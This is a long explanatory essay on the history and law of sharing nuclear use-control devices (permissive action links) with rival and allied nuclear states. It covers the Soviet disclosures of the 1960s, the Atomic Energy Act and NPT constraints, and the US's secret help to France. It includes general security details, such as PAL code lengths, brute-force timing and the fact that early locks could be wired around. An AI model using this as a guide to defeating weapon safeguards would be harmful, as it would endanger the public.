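# Whether to share nuclear use-control technology with other nuclear-armed states

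## What nuclear use-control technology is and why sharing it is disputed

Nuclear use-control technology consists of the devices and procedures that prevent unauthorized use of a nuclear weapon. The best-known device is the permissive action link, or PAL, a coded lock in or on the weapon that blocks arming or launch until someone enters the right code. American engineers built the first PALs in the early 1960s. US officials and scientists have argued ever since about whether to help other nuclear-armed countries, including rivals, install similar devices.

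If an officer in a rival country fires a nuclear missile without a valid order, it may well hit an American city. A state that has learned to lock its own weapons therefore gains when its rival's weapons have locks too, even if the two governments agree on nothing else. Some of the reasons for refusing to help are legal, and others concern what a new nuclear power might do once it felt its arsenal was under control. The decision also depends heavily on the hardware. An official can describe some kinds of use control to a foreign counterpart in a few minutes without revealing any secrets, but other kinds are so closely integrated with the warhead that nobody can explain them fully without explaining the warhead.

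### Safety and use control

In January 1961 a B-52 bomber broke up in the air near Goldsboro, North Carolina, and two nuclear bombs fell out of it. One came down by parachute with little damage. Stevens (2001) recounts in *The Origins and Evolution of S2C at Sandia National Laboratories* that the other fell free and broke apart when it hit the ground. Neither exploded. Stevens was an engineer at Sandia, the US laboratory that designs most of the non-nuclear parts of warheads, and "S2C" stands for safety, security and control. Safety here means protection against accidents such as crashes, fires, lightning and handling mistakes.

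A month before Goldsboro, members of the congressional committee on atomic energy toured American nuclear bases in Europe. On one runway they found an allied aircraft loaded with American nuclear weapons and ready to take off, with a foreign pilot in the cockpit. The only sign of US control was a young sentry with a carbine. The danger was unauthorized use rather than a malfunction. Use control protects against unauthorized use, which means use by someone who holds the weapon but has no valid order.

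In the United States, both follow a rule of thumb that insiders call "always/never". *Nuclear Surety*, from the US Department of Defense, explains that a weapon must always work when the president orders its use and must never detonate otherwise. Safety standards require that, before a warhead receives the signals that enable and arm it, the chance of a premature nuclear detonation in normal conditions not exceed one in a billion over the weapon's lifetime. The limit for each credible accident is one in a million.

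Designers try to meet those limits by putting the parts essential to a detonation behind a barrier that keeps out stray electrical energy. A component called a stronglink, at the entrance through the barrier, passes only one particular pattern of pulses, which lightning or a short circuit is very unlikely to produce. A second component, the weaklink, fails early under heat or shock, so that a burning warhead becomes inoperable before its barrier fails.

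Use control has no comparable number. Stevens defines it as the probability that an adversary can produce a nuclear detonation once physical security has already failed, but concedes that nobody can meaningfully calculate this because it depends on the threat. Making a warhead's design public doesn't change how a fire behaves, but it can change what a thief or a mutinous officer does. This seems to be an important reason why locks are harder to discuss than safety features, because an explanation of how a lock works might reach someone who wants to open it.

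Sandia also gave safety devices and locks separate hardware inside the weapon, and assigned them to separate design groups, because they should operate at different times. Both are essentially switches in the arming circuit that normally stand open. The safety switch should close as late as practicable, after the attacker has irrevocably committed the weapon to its target. The lock's switch should close soon after a valid order arrives, or the weapon will not be ready in time.

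The Department of Defense wrote in *Nuclear Weapon Use Control* (1996), "Use control and safety are inseparable". It meant that a lock has to be reviewed for safety, because it adds a part to the arming circuit and that part could make an accident more likely.

### How the main measures work

The two-person rule is the cheapest measure, and it forbids anyone from handling or using a nuclear weapon alone. The American version requires at least two people to be present whenever anyone has authorized access to a weapon. Both have passed checks on their background, health and reliability, and each must know the task well enough to notice if the other does something incorrect or unauthorized. Any army can copy the rule from a description, but it offers little protection if a whole unit decides to act together.

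An environmental sensing device keeps a warhead's arming circuit open, so that the warhead can't arm, until instruments such as accelerometers register the conditions of a real flight. For a ballistic missile, those conditions are the climb through the atmosphere, the exit from it and the re-entry. The device is mainly a safety measure, because a warhead that falls off a truck never goes through that sequence. It also hinders someone who has a warhead but no missile, and the Department of Defense, which calls it a "trajectory sensing subsystem", credits it with some control as well.

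Sandia began a rushed program in 1959 to put these sensors on all warheads bound for Europe. People had begun calling the sensors "goofproofers", which did not help the program. According to Stevens, a Sandia manager was told in response that the Air Force employed no goof-offs.

The PAL grew out of this work on sensors, almost by accident. Soldiers put demolition munitions in place on the ground, so the munitions never flew and sensors had no distinctive environment to detect. Donald Wilkes, a Sandia engineer, had invented an electromechanical switch that closed only when it received a certain series of electrical pulses from outside the weapon. The pulses could substitute for the missing environment, and they amounted to a code, though not a cryptographic one.

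In 1960 two of Wilkes's colleagues described the switch to Harold Agnew, a division leader at the Los Alamos weapons laboratory, at a briefing. Agnew then joined the congressional tour of European bases as scientific adviser. When he returned, he connected what he had seen with the switch and realized that a switch requiring a code could keep a weapon inert until someone in authority released the code. Sandia first called the device a "prescribed action link". The armed services, which were fighting civilian officials over who would control the weapons, insisted on "permissive" instead of "prescribed".

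### From a separate lock to a built-in one

President Kennedy stopped sending nuclear weapons to NATO allies until plans for locks were under way, according to the National Security Archive, a research institute in Washington that publishes declassified documents, and in June 1962 he ordered PALs for the US weapons in Europe. Kennedy's science adviser, Jerome Wiesner, had set out what a lock might be for in a memorandum attached to the White House's *National Security Action Memorandum No. 160* (1962). Wiesner listed four aims, each technically harder than the one before:

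1. to stop a single deranged individual;
2. to meet the legal and political requirements of American control;
3. to stop American or allied troops from using the weapons without authority in a crisis or in battle;
4. to make a weapon useless to a group or a foreign power that had seized it by force.

Wiesner thought the equipment then available would probably stop a person acting alone and would deter troops from using weapons without authorization. The review did not cover the legal question. The fourth aim could not be achieved until engineers could build a weapon that destroyed itself when someone tampered with the lock.

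The equipment of 1962 was crude, and Wiesner argued that because the devices were so simple and easy to install, they would not make the weapons less reliable. Bombs for aircraft and warheads for the longer-range missiles were to get an electromechanical lock with a preset numerical code. Where that would not fit, a mechanical combination lock would cover the socket for the arming plug. A display set of the electromechanical lock weighed about 25 pounds with its controller and batteries, and Sandia's staff carried it in the cabin on flights to briefings in Washington. Engineers later labeled this first type of electromechanical lock Category A. It took a four-digit code, which the crew entered on the ground with a portable device before committing the missile to its target.

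Later categories added features. Category B kept the four-digit code but let aircrew operate the lock from the cockpit. Category C used a six-digit code and limited the number of tries. Category D accepted several six-digit codes, so that one transmission could unlock a chosen group of weapons. Some of its codes were for training or for disabling the weapon. Category F uses a twelve-digit code and disables the weapon after too many wrong entries.

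Wiesner had urged that all future weapons have an electronic lock built directly into their electronics. Designers later moved the PAL deep inside the warhead and protected it so that tampering leaves the weapon unusable, which is roughly the fourth aim on the 1962 list. The PAL's inner workings remain classified.

Sharing the earliest of these locks would reveal far less about American warheads than sharing the latest. The earliest type is a switch in the arming circuit that stays open until it is closed with a code held by headquarters. An engineer in another country could design a version from that description without learning anything about an American warhead. The latest type works because of where it sits among the other parts and what those parts do when somebody interferes, so a full description of it would also reveal how the warhead arms and fires.

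The recipient state would also have reasons for caution. To fit such a lock to a Chinese or Pakistani warhead, American engineers would need to know the warhead's design, which its owners have strong reasons to keep secret. The owners might also suspect that the lock contained a hidden off switch.

The simple lock is still useful. As late as 1981, about half of the American nuclear weapons in Europe relied on mechanical combination locks. If the United States shared only the basic idea, it would be sharing something its own forces had found good enough to use for twenty years.

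Much of use control consists of measures other than locks. The Department of Defense counts operating procedures, physical security and safety rules as parts of it, alongside the design of the weapon. One method it lists is to remove critical components and store them securely elsewhere until a valid order arrives. A state that keeps its weapons de-mated, with the warhead stored apart from its missile or aircraft, has some of the same protection without any code.

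A donor can't decide who holds the codes. Wiesner noted that any level of command could hold them, and that in an emergency Washington could give them to the American officer in the field, which would put control back where it had been before the locks. Bruce Blair, a former missile launch officer, later reported that the Air Force had set the launch codes of its Minuteman missiles to eight zeros until 1977. The Air Force denied ever using such a code to enable a missile. Whoever is right, a lock provides no control if everyone knows its code, and an outside government would have a hard time telling whether its rival's locks had that flaw.

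A lock lowers the risk from each weapon, but it may also lead a government to put more weapons in exposed places. Kennedy's halt on sending weapons to allies ended once locks were on the way, and the US military, which had resisted PALs, came to accept them partly because locked weapons are easier to spread out in a crisis without losing control of them. People have disagreed about whether, in another country, the risk from wider deployment could outweigh the reduced risk from each weapon.

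### Which states could receive help

The Non-Proliferation Treaty, the 1968 agreement meant to stop the spread of nuclear weapons, divides possible recipients by whether they exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967. The five that did are the United States, Russia (as successor to the Soviet Union), Britain, France and China, and the treaty calls them nuclear-weapon states. India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea also have nuclear weapons, but the treaty does not recognize them as nuclear-weapon states. The term "nuclear-armed state" covers all nine.

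A state's class under the treaty does not depend on when it joined. China tested its first bomb in October 1964 and became a party only in March 1992, as Hecker (2026) notes in *A Personal Perspective of U.S.-China Nuclear Science and Security Cooperation*, yet it has the same standing as the United States. Nor does a state's class depend on how well it guards its weapons. Many American officials considered Pakistan's arsenal the most exposed to terrorists, but Pakistan is in the class of states that the treaty makes harder to help.

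A refusal to provide locks has not always meant a refusal to help. Hecker, a former director of Los Alamos and so hardly a detached observer, credits cooperation with the United States for better security of nuclear material in China, the same country to which Washington denied PALs. The main cases, in outline, are these:

| Recipient | Years | Request or proposal | What the United States gave |
|---|---|---|---|
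| Soviet Union | 1961–1971 | US officials raised the subject themselves | The idea of coded locks, in outline |
| France | From the early 1970s | Advice on French weapons, locks included | Negative guidance: American scientists told the French when they were on the wrong track, without handing over designs |
| Russia | From late 1991, as the Soviet Union broke up | Help in keeping warheads and nuclear material secure | Security equipment, and direct work between the two countries' weapons laboratories |
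| China | From about 1990 | Information for building PALs | No locks; exchanges on securing nuclear material |
| Pakistan | From 2001 | PALs, which US officials debated offering | No locks; training, helicopters, night-vision gear and nuclear detection equipment |

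## Telling the Soviet Union about nuclear locks, 1961–1971

American officials told the Soviet Union about coded locks largely by discussing them publicly. In 1961, when the lock was still a prototype, the Pentagon helped with an article about the idea in the *Saturday Evening Post*, a weekly with several million readers, and Soviet embassy staff could buy a copy. The article alone doesn't show that Washington meant to inform Moscow, because the Pentagon also had reason to reassure Americans that nobody would start a nuclear war by accident, but the intention became clear at the end of 1962.

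### The Cuban missile crisis and the speech in Ann Arbor

During the crisis of October 1962, President Kennedy had to worry about the American Jupiter missiles in Turkey as well as Khrushchev's missiles. Turkish forces controlled the Jupiters, and Americans kept the warheads. Kennedy had ordered locks for the weapons in Europe four months earlier, but neither the Jupiters nor their warheads had them yet. On his orders, the Joint Chiefs of Staff told the American commander in Turkey to destroy the missiles rather than let anyone launch them without the president's permission, so preventing an unauthorized launch still depended on that officer acting in time.

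He could not give such an order about Soviet weapons. On 27 October a Soviet missile crew in Cuba shot down an American U-2 spy plane and killed its pilot, and officials in Washington had to guess whether Khrushchev had ordered it. Soviet generals on the island had in fact ordered it on their own. The missile was not nuclear, but the episode shows how a local commander's decision could look like an order from Moscow.

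Before the crisis, American officials had discussed locks mainly as protection against their own troops, their allies and anyone who seized a weapon. The crisis made it harder to ignore the Soviet arsenal, because no improvement to American weapons would stop a Soviet officer from firing without orders.

Less than two months later, in December 1962, John McNaughton, the Pentagon's general counsel and a former Harvard law professor, spoke about locks at an arms control conference in Ann Arbor, Michigan. American diplomats then pointed the speech out to their Soviet counterparts, which is the best evidence that Washington wanted Moscow to pay attention.

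A speech had practical advantages over a formal offer. The Soviet government didn't have to admit that it had a problem, ask for anything, or give anything in return. American officials could check every word beforehand and leave out whatever they wanted to keep secret. But they had no good way to find out whether any Soviet weapons engineer had read the speech or had questions.

Conversations between scientists could partly fill that gap. US officials briefed American academics on the locks before the 1963 conference of Pugwash, a movement of scientists from both sides of the Cold War. The academics had no power to negotiate, but they could explain the idea to Soviet colleagues, some of whom could reach senior officials at home. The two sides had another chance to discuss the locks at a meeting in Chicago the same year.

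The Americans also reportedly let the Soviets see a film about the two-person rule. If so, the film may have been the most complete transfer of the period, because the rule involves no secret hardware.

### How much the idea was worth

Thomas Schelling, the Harvard economist and nuclear strategist who advised the Pentagon and knew McNaughton well, remarked on how simple the mechanism was. He was largely right about the first locks. Harold Agnew's memorandum of January 1961 describes the prototype in a few lines. A small coded receiver in a hard-to-reach part of the weapon controls the arming circuits, and a cable connects it to a socket near an access door. A Soviet engineer who heard this description would still have had to choose which circuits to interrupt in his own warhead.

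Schelling's remark is an exaggeration if it is meant to cover everything a good lock has to do. A four-digit code has 10,000 possible values, so someone who could try one every ten seconds would get through them all in about 28 hours unless the lock limited attempts, which the earliest electromechanical type did not.

Bypassing the lock was a more serious problem than guessing the code. American designers recognized that a person with tools and some knowledge could wire around a lock that was only attached to the weapon's circuits. The prototype's main protection was its position inside the bomb, since an intruder would have to take the bomb apart and reassemble it. In 1961 scientists at Livermore, the second American weapons design laboratory, began working on the protection against tampering that later PALs have. By 1964, more than a year after McNaughton spoke, they had shown that it could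 work. McNaughton could hardly have given away the most valuable part of the technology in Ann Arbor, because American engineers were still developing it.

A state with locks also has to decide where to keep the codes. If many headquarters hold them, more people can misuse them, but if only a few do, an enemy who destroys those few may leave the surviving weapons locked. American communications specialists had to design a system for distributing codes and taking them back after a crisis. A Soviet official who had learned only that locks existed would have had to start that work from scratch.

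Sending the message also carried little risk because its content was limited. The Soviet Union had thousands of weapons of its own, so it had much less to gain from learning how to open a stolen American weapon than a terrorist group or a state without a bomb would have. The political scientist Jeffrey Ding later attributed the success of this transfer mainly to the simplicity of the early locks.

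### The objection of 1969

In 1969 *Newsweek* reported an objection to improving Soviet control of nuclear weapons: Soviet leaders who felt surer of that control would be readier to put their nuclear forces on full alert in a crisis. An alert brings weapons closer to use and may frighten the other side into putting its own forces on alert. On this view, by helping the Soviet Union improve its control, the United States could reduce the chance of a rogue launch but make war more likely.

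The officials who favored telling Moscow thought an unauthorized launch was the worse danger, and US policy had followed that judgment since 1962. The American record gives them some support. The lack of locks did not stop the Strategic Air Command, which ran the long-range bombers and land-based missiles, from going to its highest alert of the Cold War during the Cuban crisis. Its bombers and missiles did not have coded controls until about 1976 or 1977.

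It might have held the Soviet Union back, though. Soviet leaders had long preferred tight central control of nuclear weapons, and in 1962 they relied on orders and physical separation to maintain it. According to *Warsaw Pact*, a history of Soviet nuclear operations, the warheads in Cuba were stored away from the missiles, and General Pliev, the Soviet commander on the island, could not release them on his own authority. The defense minister had declined to sign a draft order that would have given Pliev more freedom. During the crisis, the minister sent two cables forbidding any nuclear use without explicit permission from Moscow.

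A government that controls its warheads by keeping them in a depot gives up some readiness, and a reliable lock might let it take them out earlier. The objection is therefore more plausible for the Soviet Union than it would have been for the United States. But in a crisis severe enough for Moscow to expect an attack, it would probably have brought the warheads out with or without locks, and the locks would then have been worth having. The objection is strongest for milder crises, in which Soviet leaders might have kept readiness low if they had doubted their control. Nobody has shown that American information about locks led to a Soviet alert in such a crisis.

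### Whether the disclosures worked

There is reasonable evidence that Soviet weapons had locks by the end of the 1960s. It includes an article by General Vladimir Tolubko, who commanded the Soviet strategic missile forces from 1972 to 1985, and research by Stephen Meyer, a political scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology who studied Soviet nuclear operations. But a Soviet general writing for publication wanted his forces to look safe, and Meyer was studying a very secretive military from the outside. Their evidence that locks existed is better than their evidence about how many weapons had them or how hard the locks were to defeat.

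Thomas Reed, a former US secretary of the Air Force, contradicted them in his memoir, writing that the Soviet Union never had PALs and depended instead on "people watching people who watched still other people". Yet General Anatoli Gribkov, who had helped plan the Soviet deployment to Cuba, implied that Soviet forces did at some point have technical controls. The weapons left in Ukraine after the Soviet collapse are also evidence against Reed's claim. According to one assessment, by early 1994 Ukraine still lacked full operational control of the missiles and bombers on its soil mainly because it could not get around the Russian locks.

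Some of this disagreement may be about terminology. American specialists distinguish a PAL, which is part of the weapon, from a coded switch that stops a crew from launching a missile or releasing a bomb. A Soviet lock in the launch equipment would have prevented a launch, but an American engineer might not have called it a PAL. Reed could therefore be right about the warheads while Tolubko and Meyer were right that locks existed. The lock's location would matter if a weapon were stolen, because a lock in the launch equipment does not protect a warhead once a thief has removed it.

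Whether the American disclosures led the Soviet Union to adopt locks is much less certain. The evidence is mostly timing. American officials raised the subject repeatedly in 1962 and 1963, and the locks seem to have followed within a few years. A Soviet document linking the decision to McNaughton's speech or to a conversation at Pugwash would be far better evidence, but none seems to be publicly known.

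Soviet leaders had their own reasons to want locks. They already understood why control mattered, and had refused to let their commander in Cuba release a warhead. Their old method of keeping warheads in depots, apart from the missiles, was also becoming less practical. In the second half of the 1960s the Soviet Union put hundreds of long-range missiles into silos, ready to fire with their warheads attached. It needed another way to prevent an unauthorized launch, and a coded lock was an obvious candidate.

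The United States had also locked only some of its own weapons. Kennedy's 1962 order covered weapons in Europe, and as late as 1974 the US secretary of defense discovered that many short-range weapons still had no PALs. If the Soviet locks of the late 1960s were on long-range missiles, the Soviet Union had gone further with that part of its force than the United States had. Soviet engineers could have borrowed the principle of the locks but not simply copied American practice.

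The disclosures could still have saved time. American officers had resisted PALs partly because they feared a lock would fail when they needed the weapon. News that the United States was fitting them anyway would have helped any Soviet official arguing for locks against similar resistance. This is a guess, since outsiders could not see the Soviet debate, but American influence more plausibly came this way than through the technical details, which Soviet engineers could have worked out for themselves.

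The Soviet Union would probably have built locks without being told, perhaps somewhat later, so the episode is a weak example of one state making its rival's weapons safer. It better supports the narrower claim that the United States could discuss the basic idea with its main enemy with little harm to its own security.

### Where the 1971 date comes from

Some accounts date the first American approach to Moscow to 1971, but they differ on what followed. In one version the Soviets were not interested, and in another they went on to develop a similar system. Neither version names the American who made the offer or quotes a document that records it. The report that Moscow relied on people instead of locks comes from the memoir of Reed, who did not join the Pentagon until 1973 and so did not witness the events of 1971 from inside the department.

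The date may come from a real agreement on a closely related subject. On 30 September 1971 the United States and the Soviet Union signed the *Agreement on Measures to Reduce the Risk of Outbreak of Nuclear War* (U.S. Department of State, 1971). In its commentary, the department warns that an unauthorized action could trigger a nuclear war even with elaborate precautions. The agreement grew out of the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks, the first US–Soviet negotiations on limiting long-range nuclear weapons. According to the Federation of American Scientists, the two delegations had set up one working group on exchanging information after a nuclear incident and another on improving the direct link between Washington and Moscow.

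Each side promised to take the measures it considered necessary to maintain and improve its safeguards against accidental or unauthorized use, according to a summary by PNND, an international network of legislators working on nuclear disarmament. Each also promised to notify the other at once of certain incidents, including any unexplained incident that might involve a nuclear detonation, and to give advance notice of launches that would send missiles beyond its territory in the other's direction. The terms did not commit either country to supplying the other with locks.

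The procedure was also far more formal than anything in 1962, when McNaughton's speech had needed no Soviet signature. In August 1971, Sonnenfeldt sent Henry Kissinger, the president's national security adviser, new instructions for the American delegation (Sonnenfeldt 1971, *SALT Agreement on Measures to Prevent Accidental War*). The instructions required the United States to consult allies and Congress before signing, and left the final decision on timing and publicity to the president.

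The first approach came before 1971. McNaughton gave his Ann Arbor speech in 1962, the contacts between scientists followed in 1963, and *Newsweek* was already reporting the objection to better Soviet control in 1969. American negotiators may well have mentioned locks again in 1971, since they were already discussing unauthorized use with Soviet officials. A later writer could also easily have misremembered an agreement about "technical safeguards" as an offer of technology, although nobody has documented that mistake.

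## American law, the Non-Proliferation Treaty and indirect help to France, 1954–1989

McNaughton could describe coded locks freely to an audience in Ann Arbor because he kept to public information. An official who wanted to tell a foreign government more had to comply with the Atomic Energy Act of 1954 and, from March 1970, the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The Act covers secrets and the treaty covers weapons, though people often confuse the two because both limit nuclear help to foreigners. The Act can forbid an American engineer to explain a lock to a close ally. The treaty is hardly an obstacle to explaining it to France, Russia or China, but it may be an obstacle to explaining it to a country such as Pakistan.

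### What the law treats as secret

The Act's central category, Restricted Data, covers all data on the design, manufacture or use of atomic weapons, on the production of special nuclear material (chiefly plutonium and enriched uranium), and on the use of that material to produce energy. Information that fits this definition is restricted from the moment it exists, whereas most government secrets become secret only when an official decides to classify them. It stays restricted until the government removes it from the category.

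Data about a lock would seem to fall under "utilization" because the lock affects who can use the weapon, even though it adds nothing to the weapon's explosive power. If the lock is built into the warhead, the data may also fall under "design".

The government can remove information from the Restricted Data category in two ways. It can declassify the information, so that anybody may have it. It can also move information that mainly concerns the military use of weapons into a second category, called Formerly Restricted Data. Despite the name, this information is still secret, and the armed forces can protect it as they protect their other secrets. The second category includes information about storage and safety, which is much of what a foreign army would want to know to guard its weapons better.

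### Which countries may receive it

The rules on access are in the U.S. Code's *Access to Restricted Data*, which deals with the American armed forces, and in the section after it, which deals with other countries. Four paragraphs of that second section set out what the president may allow:

| Paragraph | What the United States may share | Which countries qualify |
|---|---|---|
| (a) | Data on civilian reactors, nuclear materials, health and safety, and other peaceful uses, but nothing on weapon design | Any country with an agreement for cooperation |
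| (b) | Data needed for defense plans, training, judging what enemies can do, and building compatible delivery systems | Countries that contribute substantially to the common defense |
| (c) | Data on the weapons themselves, to improve the partner's own weapons, and data on military reactors | The same allies, and for weapons data only those that have already made "substantial progress" in developing weapons |
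| (d), added in 1994 | Data needed to control and account for nuclear material and weapons, to verify a treaty, or to set common rules on classification | Any country, if sharing serves the security of both sides |

Congress added paragraph (c) in 1958 with Britain in mind. The committee behind the amendment explained that a country would need more than a few test explosions to show substantial progress. It would need laboratories, factories and a test site of its own, and the ability to make several kinds of weapon. The same law loosened paragraph (b), which until then had barred sharing any data that would reveal important information about the nuclear parts of a weapon.

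Under every paragraph the two governments need a formal agreement for cooperation, except for a few arrangements for peaceful uses already in force in 1954. For the military paragraphs the president must also find that the sharing will promote American security and not put it at unreasonable risk. The partner promises to protect what it receives, and the agreement goes to Congress, which has a limited time to block it. This is a lot of procedure for discussing a use-control device, and it makes secrecy difficult, which mattered a good deal in the French case.

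These rules also cover Formerly Restricted Data. While the data remain secret, the U.S. Code allows them to go to another country only under an agreement based on paragraph (b) or (d). The present paragraph (d) did not exist before 1994, so until then the recipient had to be an ally that contributed to the common defense. Neither the Soviet Union nor China could meet that condition.

For most of the Cold War, the law gave American officials no good way to share a nuclear secret with a rival alone. They could declassify it, but then terrorists and governments without a bomb could read it too. Washington could therefore tell Moscow only what it was willing to tell everyone about locks. This was little obstacle to sharing the simple idea of 1962, but it would have ruled out any serious explanation of the later, tamper-resistant locks.

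Paragraph (d) dropped the requirement of an alliance. Congress was plainly thinking about the former Soviet arsenal. A 1992 clause, also recorded in the U.S. Code, had let the president publish secret data on the American stockpile if former Soviet states agreed to do the same. Congress removed that clause in the 1994 law that created paragraph (d).

Paragraph (d) does not clearly cover locks. One of its purposes is to support "the control of and accounting for atomic weapons". People who guard nuclear material normally use "control" and "accounting" together to mean inventories, seals and access to storage rooms, so one could argue that Congress meant tracking weapons, not blocking their use. The opposing argument is that a coded lock is a clear means of controlling a weapon, and that paragraph (d) lacks paragraph (a)'s express exclusion of weapon design data. This broader reading seems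 somewhat better, at least for a lock that needs only modest explanation, because paragraph (d) still limits sharing to data "necessary" for the purpose.

### What an official could say about a lock

Even without an agreement, an official could say a lot about PALs. The government has published a definition of a PAL, and the code lengths of the different types and their limits on wrong entries are also in the open literature. How PALs work inside the weapon is secret. In 1976 Admiral Gerald Miller described the purpose of the PAL program to a House subcommittee, but repeatedly declined to explain how the devices worked because that was "highly classified".

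Safety devices are easier to discuss because they guard against accidents, and publishing how they work doesn't make an accident more likely. Steven Bellovin, a computer scientist at Columbia University who has collected the public evidence on PALs, notes that the government usually treats the "unique signal", the special pattern of pulses that opens a stronglink, as unclassified. Sandia's engineers have described the principle and the analysis behind it in detail.

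The boundary has also moved with time. Agnew's 1961 memorandum, since declassified, listed the arming circuits that a lock should interrupt in three older kinds of weapon. Bellovin, who is working from public documents and admits to guessing, suspects that the basic lock contains little that is sensitive and that the real secret is the protective skin that disables a weapon when someone tampers with it. If the guess is right, an American could explain an early lock fully with almost no harm to security and still break the law, because the definition of Restricted Data depends on the subject of the information. Officials consider the damage it could do when they decide whether to declassify it.

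### What Article I of the treaty forbids

Article I of the Non-Proliferation Treaty contains two promises. In the first, each nuclear-weapon state undertakes not to transfer nuclear weapons or other nuclear explosive devices, or control over them, directly or indirectly to "any recipient whatsoever". This includes allies, so the United States may not give a nuclear weapon even to Britain.

The Non-Proliferation Treaty bans the transfer of nuclear weapons, and a lock is not a nuclear weapon on any ordinary reading. Before the treaty opened for signature, American officials told their NATO allies in writing that the ban covered bombs and warheads but not missiles or other delivery systems. On that basis, the United States has supplied Britain with submarine missiles, which Britain fits with its own warheads. It is hard to see how the ban could cover a coded switch if it does not cover a whole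 missile.

The ban on transferring control also gave locks a minor legal use. American bombs were kept at allied bases, ready for allied pilots to drop in a war, and Washington had to be able to say that it had not handed over control of them. Keeping the codes to the locks helped it make that claim.

The second promise is "not in any way to assist, encourage, or induce" a non-nuclear-weapon state to manufacture or otherwise acquire nuclear weapons, or control over them. Britain, France, Russia and China are nuclear-weapon states under the treaty, so helping them with their weapons does not break this promise. France already counted as one in the 1970s, although it did not join the treaty until 1992. The promise does apply to help for India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea, which the treaty does not count as nuclear-weapon states.

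Whether the promise stops the United States from giving one of those four a lock depends on how one reads its verbs. On the narrow reading, the treaty forbids only help with making or acquiring weapons. A lock doesn't produce a warhead, make one more powerful or carry it any farther. A government that has had a hundred warheads for years has already acquired them, and helping it keep a colonel from firing one without authorization doesn't help it acquire anything. The treaty's preamble refers to the need to avert nuclear war, and it would be odd if the text prevented a measure that served that purpose without spreading weapons.

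The broad reading starts from the treaty's words "in any way". India and Pakistan are still building warheads, so they are still acquiring them, and a lock built into next year's warhead is part of its manufacture. Foreign advisers who explain where the lock should go will end up discussing the arming circuits and may correct mistakes in them. The word "encourage" covers even more. If a country builds a bomb in defiance of the treaty and then receives American equipment to secure it, other governments may conclude that the penalty for doing the same is small.

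The strength of each reading probably depends on the hardware. Advice on the two-person rule or a lock for a storage bunker door has very little to do with manufacture, but a modern PAL deep inside a warhead has a great deal to do with it, so the narrow reading is harder to defend there. But the argument about encouragement applies to any help, including the fences and training that American officials have been willing to provide, so anyone who relies on it has to explain why those are acceptable and locks are not.

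No court hears disputes about Article I, so in practice each government's lawyers decide how it applies to their own officials. Those lawyers risk more by approving a doubtful transfer than by refusing it, and American lawyers later opposed providing locks to Pakistan.

### France and the safety talks of 1971 and 1972

France was the first country to test how much help the Atomic Energy Act allowed. In the late 1950s President Eisenhower was willing to share weapons technology with the French, but the Act prevented it, and proposals in 1960 to relax the law met opposition. President Kennedy feared that helping France would make West Germany want a bomb too, but in 1961 the United States and France signed an agreement to exchange some secrets, and Kennedy asked Congress to act unusually quickly so that the exchanges could begin. According to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. Shared A-Secrets With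 France*, the agreement covered training, military planning, protection against the effects of nuclear weapons and the operation of delivery systems. These subjects, which did not include warhead design, are close to the purposes in paragraph (b). In 1964 President Johnson's White House formally ruled out help for the French nuclear force, and the 1961 agreement was suspended in 1966, when President de Gaulle took France out of NATO's military structure.

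The French had reason to worry about control of their nuclear weapons. During the generals' revolt against de Gaulle in Algeria, the French government reportedly ordered the detonation of a nuclear device there to keep it from the rebels. Yet France broke off talks with Washington on nuclear safety sometime in the 1960s and did not ask to resume them until 1970.

By then President Nixon wanted better relations with Paris. *The French Bomb, with Secret U.S. Help* (Burr, 2011) dates the first French request to December 1969, when the armaments ministry asked the Pentagon for help with ballistic missiles. Nixon met President Pompidou two months later and decided to be "forthcoming". The administration then spent about a year arguing over what that meant. Gerard Smith, who ran the government's arms control agency, asked Kissinger not to help the French missile program at all, because doing so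 could damage the arms talks with Moscow and relations with Germany.

The Wilson Center's *U.S. Secret Assistance to the French Nuclear Program, 1969-1975*, which presents the declassified American documents, describes the proposal for safety talks as less contentious than the one for help with missiles. American officials also expected to learn about the French arsenal by discussing how France protected its warheads. In March 1971 Nixon approved limited help with existing missiles in one directive and safety talks in another. Kissinger described the whole package to Nixon as a "political gesture to Paris".

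Before the talks could start, officials from the Pentagon and the State Department had to win over Senator John Pastore, who chaired the congressional committee on atomic energy. The State Department then sent instructions to the embassy in Paris in November 1971. They barred the American side from sharing Restricted Data on weapon design or any Formerly Restricted Data. Because Formerly Restricted Data included information on safety and storage, the Americans could say little in talks on nuclear safety. They could explain the principles of PALs but not the details.

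This was roughly what McNaughton had been able to tell the Soviet Union nine years earlier, so on paper an ally with its own hydrogen bomb received about as much information about locks as the main enemy. In practice, the United States may have shared more with France. Another document from December 1971 suggests that a loophole allowed some Formerly Restricted Data to pass, and face-to-face meetings allow follow-up questions that a speech doesn't. Bellovin writes that there is ample evidence that the United States offered to share design details of PALs with other nuclear powers, but the written instructions for France in 1971 weighed against sharing them.

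The talks began in June 1972. State Department officials came away thinking that the French took a "conservative" view of safety, meaning a risk-averse one. If so, the French may not have needed much persuading. French law keeps the French records closed, and it is unclear whether anything the Americans said about locks changed a French weapon.

### Negative guidance

In 1972 the French began to press for a different kind of information. They wanted smaller warheads and a new generation of missiles, including ones for submarines. In the summer of 1973 the defense minister, Robert Galley, secretly visited the United States twice to talk to Kissinger and James Schlesinger, the secretary of defense. Galley asked for "negative guidance" on the French warhead's trigger, probably the small fission bomb that sets off a hydrogen bomb.

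Under negative guidance, French scientists would describe their current or planned work, and American scientists would tell them if they were on the wrong track. As Kissinger put it, "We can say, 'That's the wrong way.'" Kissinger believed that the method did not need Congress's consent, apparently because it was not the kind of direct transfer the Act regulated, and Galley agreed.

The legal argument is weak. The Act restricts the communication of data concerning the design of weapons, and "that design will fail" is a statement about the design of weapons. An American scientist would know it was true from tests that the United States had carried out and France had not. Burr compares the method to a game of twenty questions, in which ideal yes-or-no questions could pick out one possibility from about a million (2²⁰). Weapon designers don't have a list of candidates to halve with each question,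 and learning that one approach is wrong doesn't always reveal the right one. But a single "no" could save a French team months of work and perhaps a nuclear test.

Galley may have had a better legal route. By 1973 France had tested a hydrogen bomb, deployed land-based missiles and sent its first missile submarine on patrol. A president could have argued that France had made the substantial progress required by paragraph (c), found that it still contributed to the common defense, and submitted a new agreement to Congress. Congress might well have refused. Even asking would have exposed the program, which the White House wanted to keep quiet, very likely because other allies would have asked for the same treatment.

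In any case, Kissinger was in no hurry to deliver. He wanted to use nuclear help to bind France to the United States and prevent an anti-American bloc in Western Europe. He told colleagues that he wanted to make Galley "drool". Relations then worsened over the Arab-Israeli war of October 1973. At the end of 1974, a senior Pentagon official reported that Galley's new requests were "essentially dormant".

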